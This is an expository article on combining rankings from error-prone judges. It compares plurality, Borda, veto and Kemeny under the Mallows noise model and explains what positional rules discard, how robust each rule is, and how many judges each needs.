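# Combining rankings from error-prone judges: how positional rules perform and what they discard

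## Error-prone judges and the rules that combine their rankings

Rank aggregation is the problem of combining several rankings of the same items into one. Figure-skating panels face it, as do companies that pay online workers to rank translations by quality. It is part of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions. Much of the theory is statistical because judges make mistakes, and some ways of combining their rankings cancel those mistakes better than others.

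Suppose nine judges rank three skaters, A, B and C, from best to worst. Four judges submit the ranking A, B, C; three submit B, C, A; and two submit C, B, A. The collection of all submitted rankings is called the *profile*. The number of judges is n and the number of items is m, so here n = 9 and m = 3.

The ranking the panel should announce depends partly on what the nine rankings represent. If they are preferences, no skater is better than another except in the judges' opinion, and the combined ranking is a compromise between tastes. Most of classical social choice theory treats rankings as preferences and assesses rules by axioms. One typical axiom, which Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah cite in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2015), requires the combined ranking to put one item above another whenever every judge does. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can satisfy certain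 natural combinations of axioms, so this approach does not single out a best rule.

The rankings may instead be estimates of a *true ranking*. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proposed in 1785 to treat voters as fallible observers of a fact. Each submitted ranking is then a noisy copy of the true ranking, and one rule is better than another if it returns the true ranking more often. In *Social Choice, Optimal Inference and Figure Skating*, Gordon and Truchon (2007) assume that skating judges observe the correct order with error, and use the judges' rankings to make probability statements about that order.

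A correct order exists in some cases but not in others. In *Modal Ranking*, another paper by the same three researchers, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) concede that the idea of a correct order is doubtful in political elections, where opinions are subjective, but think it suits crowdsourcing, where workers estimate something objective. Skating probably falls between the two.

### Rules that award points by position

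A *positional scoring rule* gives each item a fixed number of points for each position in a judge's ranking, adds up the points and sorts the items by total. The points may never increase from one position to the next one down, and first place must earn more than last. Four such rules come up often:

- *Plurality* gives one point for first place and nothing else.
- The *Borda count* gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, proposed it in 1770.
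- *Veto* gives one point for every position except the last.
- The *harmonic rule* gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/m.

To apply any of them, one needs only a table of how many judges put each item at each position. This table is the *position matrix*. For the nine skating judges it looks like this:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

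Multiplying each row by the points for each position gives the totals.

| Rule | Points | A | B | C | Combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 5.67 | 6 | 4.83 | B, A, C |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 8 | 12 | 7 | B, A, C |
| Veto | 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 9 | 5 | B, C, A |

Skater A wins under plurality and comes last under veto, even though the judges' rankings are the same. A has the most first places and also the most last places, so A's result depends on how much weight the rule gives to each.

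Sorting items by Borda score is the same as sorting them by average position, which in this example is 1.67 for B, 2.11 for A and 2.22 for C. Adding the same constant to every position's points doesn't change the order, which is why some writers let the Borda points run from m down to 1.

### Pairwise counts and the Kemeny rule

Another way to summarize the profile is with *pairwise counts*, which record how many judges prefer each item to each of the others. Five of the nine judges put B above A, five put C above A, and seven put B above C. All three majorities agree with the ranking B, C, A.

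Borda scores can also be computed from these pairwise counts, because an item earns one point from a judge for each rival the judge placed below it. B's score is 5 + 7 = 12. The pairwise counts also contain information that the scores don't, and this is a large part of what positional rules discard.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. If three judges submit the rankings ABC, BCA, and CAB, then two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so a rule that relies on pairwise counts needs some way to break the cycle.

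The most important rule here is the *Kemeny rule*, named after the mathematician John Kemeny. It picks the ranking with the smallest total *Kendall tau distance* to the submitted rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items that they order differently. For example, the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A are at distance 2, because A comes before B and C in the first and after both in the second, while B comes before C in both. For the skating panel, the Kemeny rule picks B, C, A, which has a total distance of 10: four judges disagree with it about A and B, four about A and C, and two about B and C. The Borda ranking B, A, C has a total of 11, and the plurality ranking A, B, C has 12. The other three possible rankings have totals of 15, 16 and 17.

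With three items there are only six totals to compare, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million. Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, proved that finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three judges, which means in practice that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. The proof covers profiles in which every pair splits the judges two to one. The problem is no longer hard if more than two thirds of the judges agree on the order of each pair, because, as Madarasi notes, the majorities then cannot form a cycle and the Kemeny ranking can follow them.

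So plurality, Borda and Kemeny give the skating panel three different results. Choosing between them on statistical grounds requires an assumption about how judges make errors.

### The Mallows model

Condorcet assumed that a judge compares every pair of items and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, between 1/2 and 1, and that the mistakes are independent. Comparisons made this way can contradict each other, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When that happens, the judge discards all the comparisons and starts again, submitting a ranking only when they are consistent. Statisticians call this the *Mallows model*, after Colin Mallows, who described it in 1957.

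To submit a ranking at Kendall tau distance d from the true one, a judge has to make exactly d mistakes and get every other pair right. Each mistake replaces a factor of p with a factor of 1−p. Relative to the correct ranking, then, each mistake multiplies the probability by

φ = (1−p)/p,

and the probability of submitting a ranking at distance d is φ^d / Z. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals (1+φ)(1+φ+φ²)…(1+φ+…+φ^(m−1)), and it is the same whichever ranking is the true one.

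Suppose the true ranking is A, B, C and a judge gets each comparison right with probability p = 2/3, so that φ = 1/2. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, and two of these are cycles, with probabilities 4/27 and 2/27. The judge therefore has to start again 2/9 of the time. The six consistent outcomes together have probability 21/27, and dividing each one's probability by 21/27 gives the final column.

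| Submitted ranking | Pairs wrong | Probability on one attempt | Probability in the Mallows model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/27 | 8/21 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/27 | 4/21 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4/27 | 4/21 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/27 | 2/21 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/27 | 2/21 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/27 | 1/21 |

The table also gives the expected scores from such a judge under a positional rule. A comes first with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. The expected Borda scores are 10/7 for A, 1 for B and 4/7 for C. Both sets of numbers follow the true order, so with enough judges both plurality and Borda will produce that order.

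Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns that p, the chance of a correct answer in a single comparison, is not the chance that the pair appears in the right order in the finished ranking. In the example, A finishes above C with probability 16/21, or about 76%, rather than 67%, because discarding cycles favors rankings that get the extremes right. For neighbors in the true ranking, such as A and B, the two chances are equal.

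Judges rarely err when φ is near 0 and rank almost at random when it is near 1. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) simulated 1,000 voters ranking seven items, with φ set at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A voter gets a single comparison right 77% of the time at 0.3 but only 53% at 0.9. Perfect rankings also become rarer as the number of items grows. With φ = 1/2, a judge ranks three items perfectly 38% of the time, but seven items less than 3% of the time.

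### Why the Kemeny ranking is the most likely one

If the judges err independently, the probability of the whole profile is the product of the probabilities of the individual rankings. For any candidate true ranking, that product is φ^D / Z^n, where D is the total Kendall tau distance between the candidate and the submitted rankings. Since φ is less than 1 and Z does not depend on the candidate, the profile is most probable when D is smallest. The ranking that minimizes D is the Kemeny ranking, so it is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking.

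Condorcet came close to this result, but his writing was obscure and the mathematics of probability was still at an early stage. Young worked out the correct rule some two centuries later in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988). The only difference in Young's version of the model is that each judge's comparisons need not be consistent. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) defends this change by arguing that a judge's best pair-by-pair approximation of a ranking may well contain a cycle. The most likely ranking is the same with or without the consistency requirement, because restarting when a judge's comparisons are inconsistent changes only the constant Z.

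The next table applies the model to the skating panel. It gives the probability of each of the six rankings after the judges submitted theirs, for two levels of error, assuming that all six were equally likely beforehand.

| Candidate true ranking | Total distance | Probability if φ = 0.5 | Probability if φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 10 | 55% | 23% |
| B, A, C | 11 | 28% | 21% |
| A, B, C | 12 | 14% | 19% |
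| C, B, A | 15 | 2% | 14% |
| C, A, B | 16 | 1% | 12% |
| A, C, B | 17 | under 1% | 11% |

The Kemeny ranking leads in both columns, as it must, because the argument holds for any φ between 0 and 1. But with fairly good judges it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and with poor judges it is wrong more than three times in four.

A panel might also want to know which skater is most likely to be best, rather than which full ranking is most likely. With φ = 0.9, adding up the rows gives B a 44% chance of being the best skater, A 30% and C 26%. This puts A second, as in the Borda ranking, whereas the Kemeny ranking puts A last. Condorcet argued that an item that beats every other by a majority is most likely to be best. Young showed that this is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate. It does so when errors are frequent enough, according to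 the summary of Young's results in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012).

These results rest on assumptions that real panels are likely to break. The model assumes that, in any single comparison, a judge is as likely to misorder the best and worst skaters as two who are nearly equal. It also assumes that all judges are equally skilled, that they don't share mistakes, as judges who trained at the same school might, and that they are all trying to report the same true ranking. In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis and colleagues call Condorcet's model "quite unrealistic". Researchers still use it because they can calculate with it and test different rules under the same conditions.

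### Three meanings of "robust"

Researchers often praise a rule as robust. They may mean any of three things by this, and a rule can do well in one sense and badly in another.

One way to evaluate a rule is to assume that judges' errors are random and follow a specific model, usually Mallows, and ask how often the rule returns the true ranking. In the three-item example, as judges are added, the average Borda scores approach 10/7, 1 and 4/7, and the shares of first places, which plurality uses, approach 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Both rules therefore recover the true ranking with enough judges. They need different numbers of judges to make a chance reversal of two items unlikely, and for plurality that number can become very large as the number of items, m, grows.

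In practice, nobody knows which model describes the judges' random errors, but one can look for a rule that works under a whole family of models. Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) require *accuracy in the limit*, meaning that the probability of returning the true ranking approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. They ask which rules have this property under every model in which rankings closer to the truth are more probable than rankings further away.

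"Closer" depends on how distance is measured. Kendall tau distance counts reversed pairs, while the footrule distance, another common measure, adds up how many places each item has moved. A rule may be accurate under every model built on one distance but fail under some model built on another. The guarantee covers many models, but it doesn't establish how accurate a rule is with a particular number of judges, whether nine or nine hundred.

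When a few judges are biased, bribed or confused, their errors are not random, and the rule should limit the damage. *Figure Skating Fairness*, an undated note on Olympic judging, describes two systems meant to reduce the influence of any one judge. One gave the gold medal to the skater with the lowest median rank. The other, used in diving and gymnastics, averaged the scores after trimming the extremes. Bassett and Persky (1999), in *Robust Voting*, argue generally for replacing Borda's average position with the median position, which does not depend on how far an outlying judge is from the rest.

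The median's advantage is narrower than it sounds. Suppose five judges submit A, B, C and four submit B, A, C. Borda puts A first, by 14 points to 13. If two of the four move A to last place, B wins by 13 to 12. The median and the Kemeny rule both keep A first, because a majority still prefers A. The Borda count's vulnerability to this tactic is well known, and Borda reportedly answered that the scheme was meant only for honest people.

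But if one of the three judges on the original skating panel who submitted B, C, A switches to A, B, C, two narrow majorities reverse. Skater A moves from last to first under both the Kemeny rule and median position, while the Borda ranking stays the same. Those two rules are sensitive to who holds the deciding vote in a close split, whereas Borda is sensitive to how far a judge moves an item.

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) studies a much harsher case than one stray judge. Rankings are drawn from a Mallows model, and an adversary who has read all of them replaces a fraction ε with any rankings it likes. The true ranking cannot always be recovered exactly, but for ε below 10%, Liu and Moitra give an algorithm whose error depends on ε and φ and does not grow with the number of items, m. The guarantee requires on the order of (m/ε)² judges, ignoring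 logarithmic factors. For ten items and 5% corruption, that is tens of thousands of judges, so the result is more useful for a large website than for a small judging panel.

The Kemeny rule has no such protection. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, measure the smallest share of the rankings that an adversary must alter to move a rule's output by a given amount. In one of their examples, with four items, altering less than 5% of the rankings is enough to reverse more than half of the pairs in the Kemeny ranking. The share needed depends heavily on the profile. It is large when nearly all the judges submit the same ranking, but when the rankings are close to evenly spread, altering a small share can reverse the result. They also compare rules that minimize other distances, including the Borda count, and find that none is the most resistant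 at every level of damage.

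## What positional rules discard

A positional rule reduces a profile to the position matrix, then to a total for each item, and finally to an order. At each step, different inputs can produce the same output, and later steps cannot recover the difference.

A rough measure of the loss is how many numbers are free to vary at each stage, for a given number of judges. A profile records how many judges submitted each of the m! possible rankings. These counts add up to n, so m!−1 of them are free. The position matrix has m² entries, but each row adds up to n, because every judge puts the item somewhere, and each column adds up to n, because every judge fills every position. The last row and column therefore follow from the rest, which leaves (m−1)² free numbers. The m totals add up to n times the points that each judge hands out, so m−1 of them are free. Pairwise counts are not one of these stages,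 but they are a useful comparison, with one free number for each pair of items.

| | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 5 | 23 | 119 | 3,628,799 |
| Position matrix | 4 | 9 | 16 | 81 |
| Pairwise counts | 3 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Totals | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Anderson, Camara and Pike (2020) prove the result for the position matrix in *Positional Voting and Doubly Stochastic Matrices*. Their result has one more free number because they let the number of judges vary.

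These figures show how much a rule can lose, but it may lose less on a particular panel. The skating panel's position matrix, for instance, loses nothing. Skater A never comes second and B never comes last, so the only possible rankings are ABC, BCA and CBA. The first-place counts then show that four, three and two judges submitted them, respectively. Reducing the matrix to totals does lose information. B's Borda score of 12 came from three first places and six second places, but six first places and three last places would give the same score.

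### Profiles that share a position matrix

The position matrix does not record which positions occurred together in one judge's ranking. Suppose three judges submit ABC, BCA and CAB, while the three judges on another panel submit ACB, CBA and BAC. On both panels each item comes first once, second once and third once. Every entry in both matrices is 1, and every positional rule declares a three-way tie. But the two panels have opposite majorities on every pair:

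| Pair | ABC, BCA, CAB | ACB, CBA, BAC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 2 to 1 | B wins 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B wins 2 to 1 | C wins 2 to 1 |
| C and A | C wins 2 to 1 | A wins 2 to 1 |

With three items, a profile has five free numbers and its position matrix has four, so the matrix loses only one. The lost number measures the balance between two cycles of rankings, ABC, BCA, CAB and ACB, CBA, BAC. If two profiles have the same matrix, one can be turned into the other by removing the same number of judges from each ranking in one cycle and adding that number to each ranking in the other.

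The range of possibilities grows quickly with more items. Boehmer, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections*, studied how different two profiles with the same matrix can be. It is easy to find one profile for a given matrix by repeatedly picking any ranking that uses only nonzero entries and subtracting it from the matrix until nothing is left. An older theorem guarantees that such a ranking always exists if the rows and columns all have the same sum.

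Counting all the profiles is much harder. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete even with three judges, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They represented the matrix as a diagram, with items on one side, positions on the other and a line wherever a judge put an item at a position. One judge's ranking is a set of lines that joins each item to a different position. Splitting the matrix into three rankings amounts to coloring the lines with three colors so that no two lines of the same color share an endpoint, and they showed that counting such colorings is #P-hard.

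Because they had no practical way to sample these profiles evenly, Boehmer and colleagues used a randomized version of the subtraction method. They generated 480 artificial profiles with eight items and 80 judges, and built 100 pairs of profiles from each position matrix. For each pair, they counted the swaps of neighboring items needed to turn one profile into the other, after matching up the judges and relabeling the items to minimize the count. For about half of the matrices, the most distant pair was more than 20% of the maximum distance apart (about 2.8 swaps per judge, out of a maximum of 14).

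In all of those matrices, each item appeared roughly equally often at each position. When the judges largely agreed, profiles with the same matrix were much more alike. This step therefore discards less information when the judges are accurate than when they are poor.

The same experiment found that the matrix usually does not determine the majority winner, an item that more than half of the judges prefer in each pairwise comparison with another item. On average, 2.6 of the eight items were the majority winner in at least one profile with a given matrix, and for 120 of the 480 matrices, four or more were. Although 94 of the original profiles had no majority winner, 478 of the 480 matrices were consistent with at least one profile that did.

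A position matrix can still rule out some items as the majority winner. Suppose 70 of 100 judges put D in their top three, and only 15 put C in their top two. Then at least 55 judges have D in the top three but don't have C in the top two, so they must rank D above C. C loses to D and cannot be the majority winner. Boehmer and colleagues extend this test from single rivals to groups of rivals. The extended test isn't guaranteed to catch every impossible winner, but across the 480 matrices it missed only six.

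The matrix can also show some patterns in the rankings. A profile is *single-peaked* if the items can be arranged in a line, such as from politically left to right, so that each judge's top two, top three and so on form an unbroken stretch of that line. In the same data set, whenever a matrix could have come from a single-peaked profile, the original profile was single-peaked.

Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, accept this loss for speed. They compare elections by their position matrices because comparing the rankings themselves is NP-hard, and they acknowledge that the resulting distances are less precise.

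### From positions to totals

Suppose ten judges rank five items. Five judges put item X first and five put it last, while all ten put item Y third. Both items have an average position of 3 and a Borda score of 20. The panel may contain two schools of judging that disagree about X, or half of the judges may have reversed their rankings by mistake. Someone who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect either. Plurality and veto do separate the two items, but in opposite directions, with X winning 5 to 0 under plurality and Y winning 10 to 5 under veto.

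Each item's row in the position matrix has m−1 free numbers, and a scoring rule replaces them with one. Using several rules recovers more of the row. Skater A, for example, has a plurality score of 4 and a Borda score of 8. Four first places are worth eight Borda points, so A has no second places, and the other five judges ranked A last. In general, the totals from m−1 sufficiently different rules determine the whole matrix.

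Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007), in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, describe this loss using linear algebra. They write a profile as a list of m! counts, one for each possible ranking. A scoring rule is then a *linear map* from that list to the list of totals, because merging two panels adds their totals and doubling every count doubles the totals.

The *kernel* of the map contains all the changes to a profile that leave every total unchanged. Replacing the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB with ACB, CBA and BAC is in the kernel of every scoring rule, because it doesn't alter the position matrix. Other changes are in the kernel of one rule but not another. If a judge switches from ABC to ACB, the plurality scores stay the same but the Borda scores change. If two judges switch from ABC and CBA to ACB and BCA, each candidate still has two Borda points, but the plurality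 scores change because B replaces C in one first place.

The *effective space* contains everything at right angles to the kernel. Any profile splits into a part in the kernel, which has no influence on the totals, and a part in the effective space, which determines them. The effective space of a scoring rule has one dimension for the number of judges and only m−1 others. With ten items, the kernel has the other 3,628,790 dimensions.

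Two sets of points are *equivalent* if multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant produces the other. Equivalent points always give the same order. Daugherty and colleagues prove that, once the points are shifted to average zero, the effective spaces of two rules share only zero unless the rules are equivalent or one is the reverse of the other.

Despite how this sounds, the information plurality and Borda use is related. Two lines that meet at only one point can still run in almost the same direction. A more useful measure of the overlap is the correlation between the scores the two rules assign to each position, which is also the correlation between an item's totals under the two rules if judges rank at random. Between plurality and Borda, the correlation is √(3/(m+1)), or 0.87 with three items and 0.52 with ten. Between plurality and veto, it is 1/(m−1), which falls from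 0.5 with three items to 0.11 with ten. The correlation between any two scoring rules is positive, because every scoring rule gives at least as many points for a higher position as for a lower one.

The orders can nevertheless differ widely. In an eleven-judge example from Daugherty and colleagues, three judges submit ABC, two submit ACB, two submit BCA and four submit CBA. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s points and last place nothing, the totals are 5 for A, 2 + 7s for B and 4 + 4s for C.

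| Points for second place (s) | Combined ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| More than 2/3 | B, C, A |

Plurality corresponds to s = 0, Borda to s = 1/2 and veto to s = 1, so each picks a different winner. The harmonic rule is equivalent to s = 1/4, where A and C tie.

Four of the six possible orders appear in the table, the most that any three-item profile can produce. The mathematician Donald Saari proved that changing the points can produce at most m! − (m−1)! different orders without ties from a single profile of m items, and that some profiles reach this limit. With ten items, the limit is 3,265,920 orders, nine tenths of all possible orders.

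Daugherty and colleagues prove an even stronger result about the totals themselves. Suppose there are up to m−1 sets of points, each averaging zero and none a combination of the others. For any totals chosen for each set that also average zero, some profile yields all of those totals at once. Anderson and colleagues show how to build such a profile. They first solve a system of linear equations for a matrix that converts each set of points into its chosen totals. Some of the matrix's entries may be negative, so they add the same constant to every entry and rescale, which doesn't change the order of the items under any rule. They then use a classical theorem to split the result into individual rankings.

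These theorems show what is possible but not how often it happens. If every judge submits the true ranking, every scoring rule that gives fewer points to each lower position returns that ranking.

Anderson and colleagues also give an example with 38 judges and four items. The last three columns of the table show the totals for three choices of points.

| Item | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
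|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 5 | 47 | 37 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 15 | 7 | 16 | 95 | 63 |
| C | 0 | 31 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 69 |
| D | 17 | 0 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 93 | 59 |

D wins under plurality, B wins with points of 5, 2, 1 and 0, and C wins under Borda despite coming last under plurality. An official who sees the position matrix before setting the points could therefore choose which of the three wins. No choice of points would make A win, because more judges put B than A in first place, in the top two and in the top three. Every scoring rule's totals are weighted sums of these three counts, with nonnegative weights, so B always finishes ahead of A.

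### What Borda keeps from pairwise counts

The Borda count has a property that no other scoring rule shares: one can calculate its scores from pairwise counts as well as from positions. Let X(a, r) be the number of judges who put item a at position r, and let N(a, b) be the number who prefer a to b. Position r earns m−r points, one for each item below it, so adding up over all judges gives

Σ (m−r) · X(a, r) = Σ N(a, b),

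where the left side runs over all positions r and the right side over all items b other than a.

Daugherty and colleagues prove algebraically that pairwise counts determine the totals only under Borda, its reverse and rules equivalent to them. A more elementary argument also works. Suppose there are two panels of two judges, and all four judges agree about everything except the order of three neighboring items, x, y and z. The judges on the first panel order these items xyz and zyx, and those on the second order them xzy and yzx. The pairwise counts are identical because the two judges on each panel disagree about all three pairs. On the first panel, y is in the middle twice, while on the second it is once at the top of the three and once at the bottom. If pairwise counts determine the totals, y must earn the same number of points on both panels, so the points for the middle position must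 be halfway between the other two. The same is true for any three neighboring positions, so all the points must be equally spaced.

This property ties Borda to majority opinion. A majority winner gets more than n/2 points from each of its m−1 comparisons. Its Borda score is therefore above the average for all items, n(m−1)/2, so it cannot come last. Under any positional rule not equivalent to Borda, the majority winner comes last in some profile. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (Crisman and Orrison, 2015) describes a similar link between Borda and the Kemeny rule. Borda always places Kemeny's top item above Kemeny's bottom item, and Kemeny always places Borda's top item above Borda's bottom item. No other positional rule offers any such guarantee.

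Borda still discards most of the pairwise information. With ten items, the pairwise counts have 45 free numbers, of which the Borda scores preserve nine. The other 36 describe cycles. For the skating panel, the split looks like this:

| Comparison | Margin in judges | Part that Borda keeps | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | −8/3 | +5/3 |
| B over C | +5 | +10/3 | +5/3 |
| C over A | +1 | −2/3 | +5/3 |

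The third column is the difference between the two items' Borda scores, multiplied by 2/m. The remainder is the same for all three comparisons and forms a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Without the cycle, A would be slightly ahead of C, as in the Borda ranking. The cycle favors C by enough to reverse that order, so the Kemeny rule returns B, C, A. Crisman and Orrison show that Borda and Kemeny belong to a single family of rules that differ only in how much weight they give to the cyclic part, with Borda giving it none. Whether ignoring the cyclic part is a mistake depends on how judges err, since it affects which ranking is most likely under the Mallows model but is irrelevant under some others.

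Some information in the complete rankings is missing from both the position matrix and the pairwise counts. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, two judges on one panel submit ABCD and two submit BADC, while the four judges on a second panel submit ABCD, ABDC, BACD and BADC. The two panels have the same position matrix and pairwise counts. But on the first panel, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, which may be a sign of two camps, while on the second panel the two preferences are unrelated.

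The two summaries share only the Borda scores, so it is easy to calculate how much information is missing from both. With three items, together they determine the entire profile. With four items, they contain 12 of the profile's 23 free numbers, and with ten items, 117 of more than 3.6 million.

### From totals to an order

The last step, sorting the totals, discards the margins between them. Suppose all nine judges on one panel submit ABC, giving A, B and C Borda scores of 18, 9 and 0. On a second panel of nine, three judges submit ABC, three submit BCA, two submit CAB and one submits ACB, giving scores of 10, 9 and 8. Both panels produce the order ABC. Under the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, and with all six orders equally likely beforehand, the probability that ABC is the true ranking is 99.6% given the first panel's rankings but only 56% given the second's.

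Sorting the totals also removes the remaining evidence of disagreement. Totals can't show which judges disagreed or about what, as items X and Y illustrated, but they give some indication of how much the panel disagreed overall. Nine judges can give A 18 points only if all of them put A first, while scores of 10, 9 and 8 can come only from a divided panel. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, can be calculated from these totals alone. It equals 1 for the first panel and about 0.01 for the second, although the announced order is the same for both.

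The margins also matter when more rankings arrive. If a tenth judge on each panel submits CBA, the first panel's order doesn't change, while the second panel ends in a three-way tie at 10 points each. Someone who kept only the announced orders could not work out either result.

### How many bits a summary needs

In many elections, local offices count the votes and send their results to a central office. In *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues ask how short a local office's report can be while still letting the central office find the winner, whatever rankings come in from elsewhere. They call the smallest number of bits that always suffices a voting rule's *compilation complexity*. This matters in practice because voters can check an election more easily if each district publishes a short summary that anyone can add up.

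How much a rule can discard depends on how many groups of profiles it must distinguish. Two profiles can share a summary only if they lead to the same winner whatever rankings are added. For plurality, they must have the same number of first places for each item. If they differ, some item x has more first places in one profile and some item y has more in the other, and a suitable set of further rankings makes x win in the first case and y in the second. For Borda, the two profiles must have the same Borda scores. For any rule that relies on pairwise counts and always elects a majority winner when there is one, they must agree on every pairwise count. The Kemeny rule is one such rule if the top item of its ranking is taken as the winner.

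The following table applies these results to ten items and 1,000 judges. The rates of growth assume many more judges than items.

| Summary | Bits | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Final order | 22 | m log m |
| First places | 72 | m log(n/m) |
| Borda scores | 119 | m log(nm) |
| Pairwise counts | 449 | m² log n |
| Position matrix | 808 | m² log n |
| Complete profile, without judges' names | about 13,300 | at most n log(m!) |

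The figures for Borda scores, pairwise counts and the position matrix come from storing each free number separately. A more efficient code might save some bits, but it could not save many for large panels. Xia and Conitzer's *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* corrects small errors in two of the earlier proofs and shows that the rate for Borda is the best possible, up to a constant factor. It proves the same for the position matrix under Bucklin's rule, which counts first places, then adds second places, and so on, until an item reaches a majority. A rule that uses the whole position matrix therefore needs a longer report than Borda does, but only about twice the length needed for pairwise counts.

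Under the Mallows model, the 449 bits of pairwise counts contain as much evidence about the true ranking as the complete profile does. The number of bits in a summary therefore does not measure how much it reveals about that ranking.

Reports can be much shorter when only a few judges have yet to submit a ranking. Xia and Conitzer point out that the report can then omit the exact score of any item too far behind the leader to catch up. If one judge remains and there are ten items, an item more than nine Borda points behind cannot win, so the report needs to give each item's distance from the leader only up to that limit. This takes 35 bits instead of 119, and the 35 does not grow with the number of judges who have already submitted rankings.

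## How many judges each rule needs

Under the Mallows model, plurality and the Borda count both return the true ranking if enough judges take part. In their 2015 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues ask how many are enough. A rule's *sample complexity* is the smallest number of judges with which it returns the true ranking, whichever ranking that is, with probability at least 1−ε, where ε is the chance of failure the organizers are willing to accept. In crowdsourcing, every ranking takes time and costs money, so the sample complexity effectively sets the budget.

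The standard is strict, because a result with a single neighboring pair reversed counts as a failure. With ten items and φ = 1/2, a judge gets about 7 of the 45 pairs wrong on average, and only one judge in 296 submits the true ranking. At ε = 0.05, a rule must recover that ranking 95% of the time, even though probably nobody on a panel of a hundred submitted it.

### Rules that follow the majorities

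A *pairwise-majority consistent rule* returns the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority, whenever such a ranking exists. The Kemeny rule has this property, and so do several rules that resolve cycles differently. For example, Copeland's method sorts items by how many others they beat, and ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The Borda count does not have this property. On the skating panel, all three majorities agreed with the ranking B, C, A, but Borda returned B, A, C.

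These rules can give different results only when the majorities contain a tie or a cycle. Calculating how many judges it takes to make every majority right at once therefore covers all of the rules.

The proof starts with one judge and one pair. Suppose item a is above item b in the true ranking. Match each ranking that has a above b with the ranking that results from swapping the two. The swap adds at least 1 to the Kendall tau distance from the true ranking, so the second ranking is at most φ times as probable as the first. Adding up all the matched rankings, a judge is at most φ times as likely to get the pair wrong as to get it right. The chance of getting it right is therefore at least 1/(1+φ), and the expected margin, the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong, is at least

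δ = (1−φ)/(1+φ).

With φ = 1/2, this is 1/3.

For neighbors in the true ranking, the margin is exactly δ. Pairs further apart are easier. Mallows found the exact probability in 1957, and Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, use it to explain why the required number of judges grows so slowly. A judge puts two items that are d places apart in the right order with probability

(d+1)/(1−φ^(d+1)) − d/(1−φ^d).

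| Places apart in the true ranking | Chance that a judge orders the pair correctly (φ = 1/2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% |
| 5 | 93.4% |
| 9 | 99.2% |

If each of n judges scores +1 for ordering the pair correctly and −1 otherwise, the majority is right when the total is positive. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. For these scores, it implies that the majority is wrong or tied with probability at most exp(−nδ²/2).

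Finally, the chance that at least one majority is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the chances for all m(m−1)/2 pairs. That sum is at most ε if

n ≥ (2/δ²) · ln(m(m−1)/(2ε)).

In the ten-item example, the right side is 18 · ln 900, or 122.4, so 123 judges are enough.

The published proof uses exp(−2nδ²) where it should use exp(−nδ²/2). The published exponent is correct for quantities with a range of 1, but these scores have a range of 2. The published formula would give 35 judges, and with that many, at least one majority would be wrong more than 15% of the time. The error affects only the constant, so the theorem that a number of judges of order ln(m/ε) is enough still holds.

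The corrected figure is conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality also covers worse cases. With 55 judges, the binomial distribution gives a 0.53% chance that most judges put a particular pair of true neighbors in the wrong order. The chances for the nine such pairs add up to just under 5%, and the other 36 pairs add almost nothing. The rules in this family therefore need about 55 judges.

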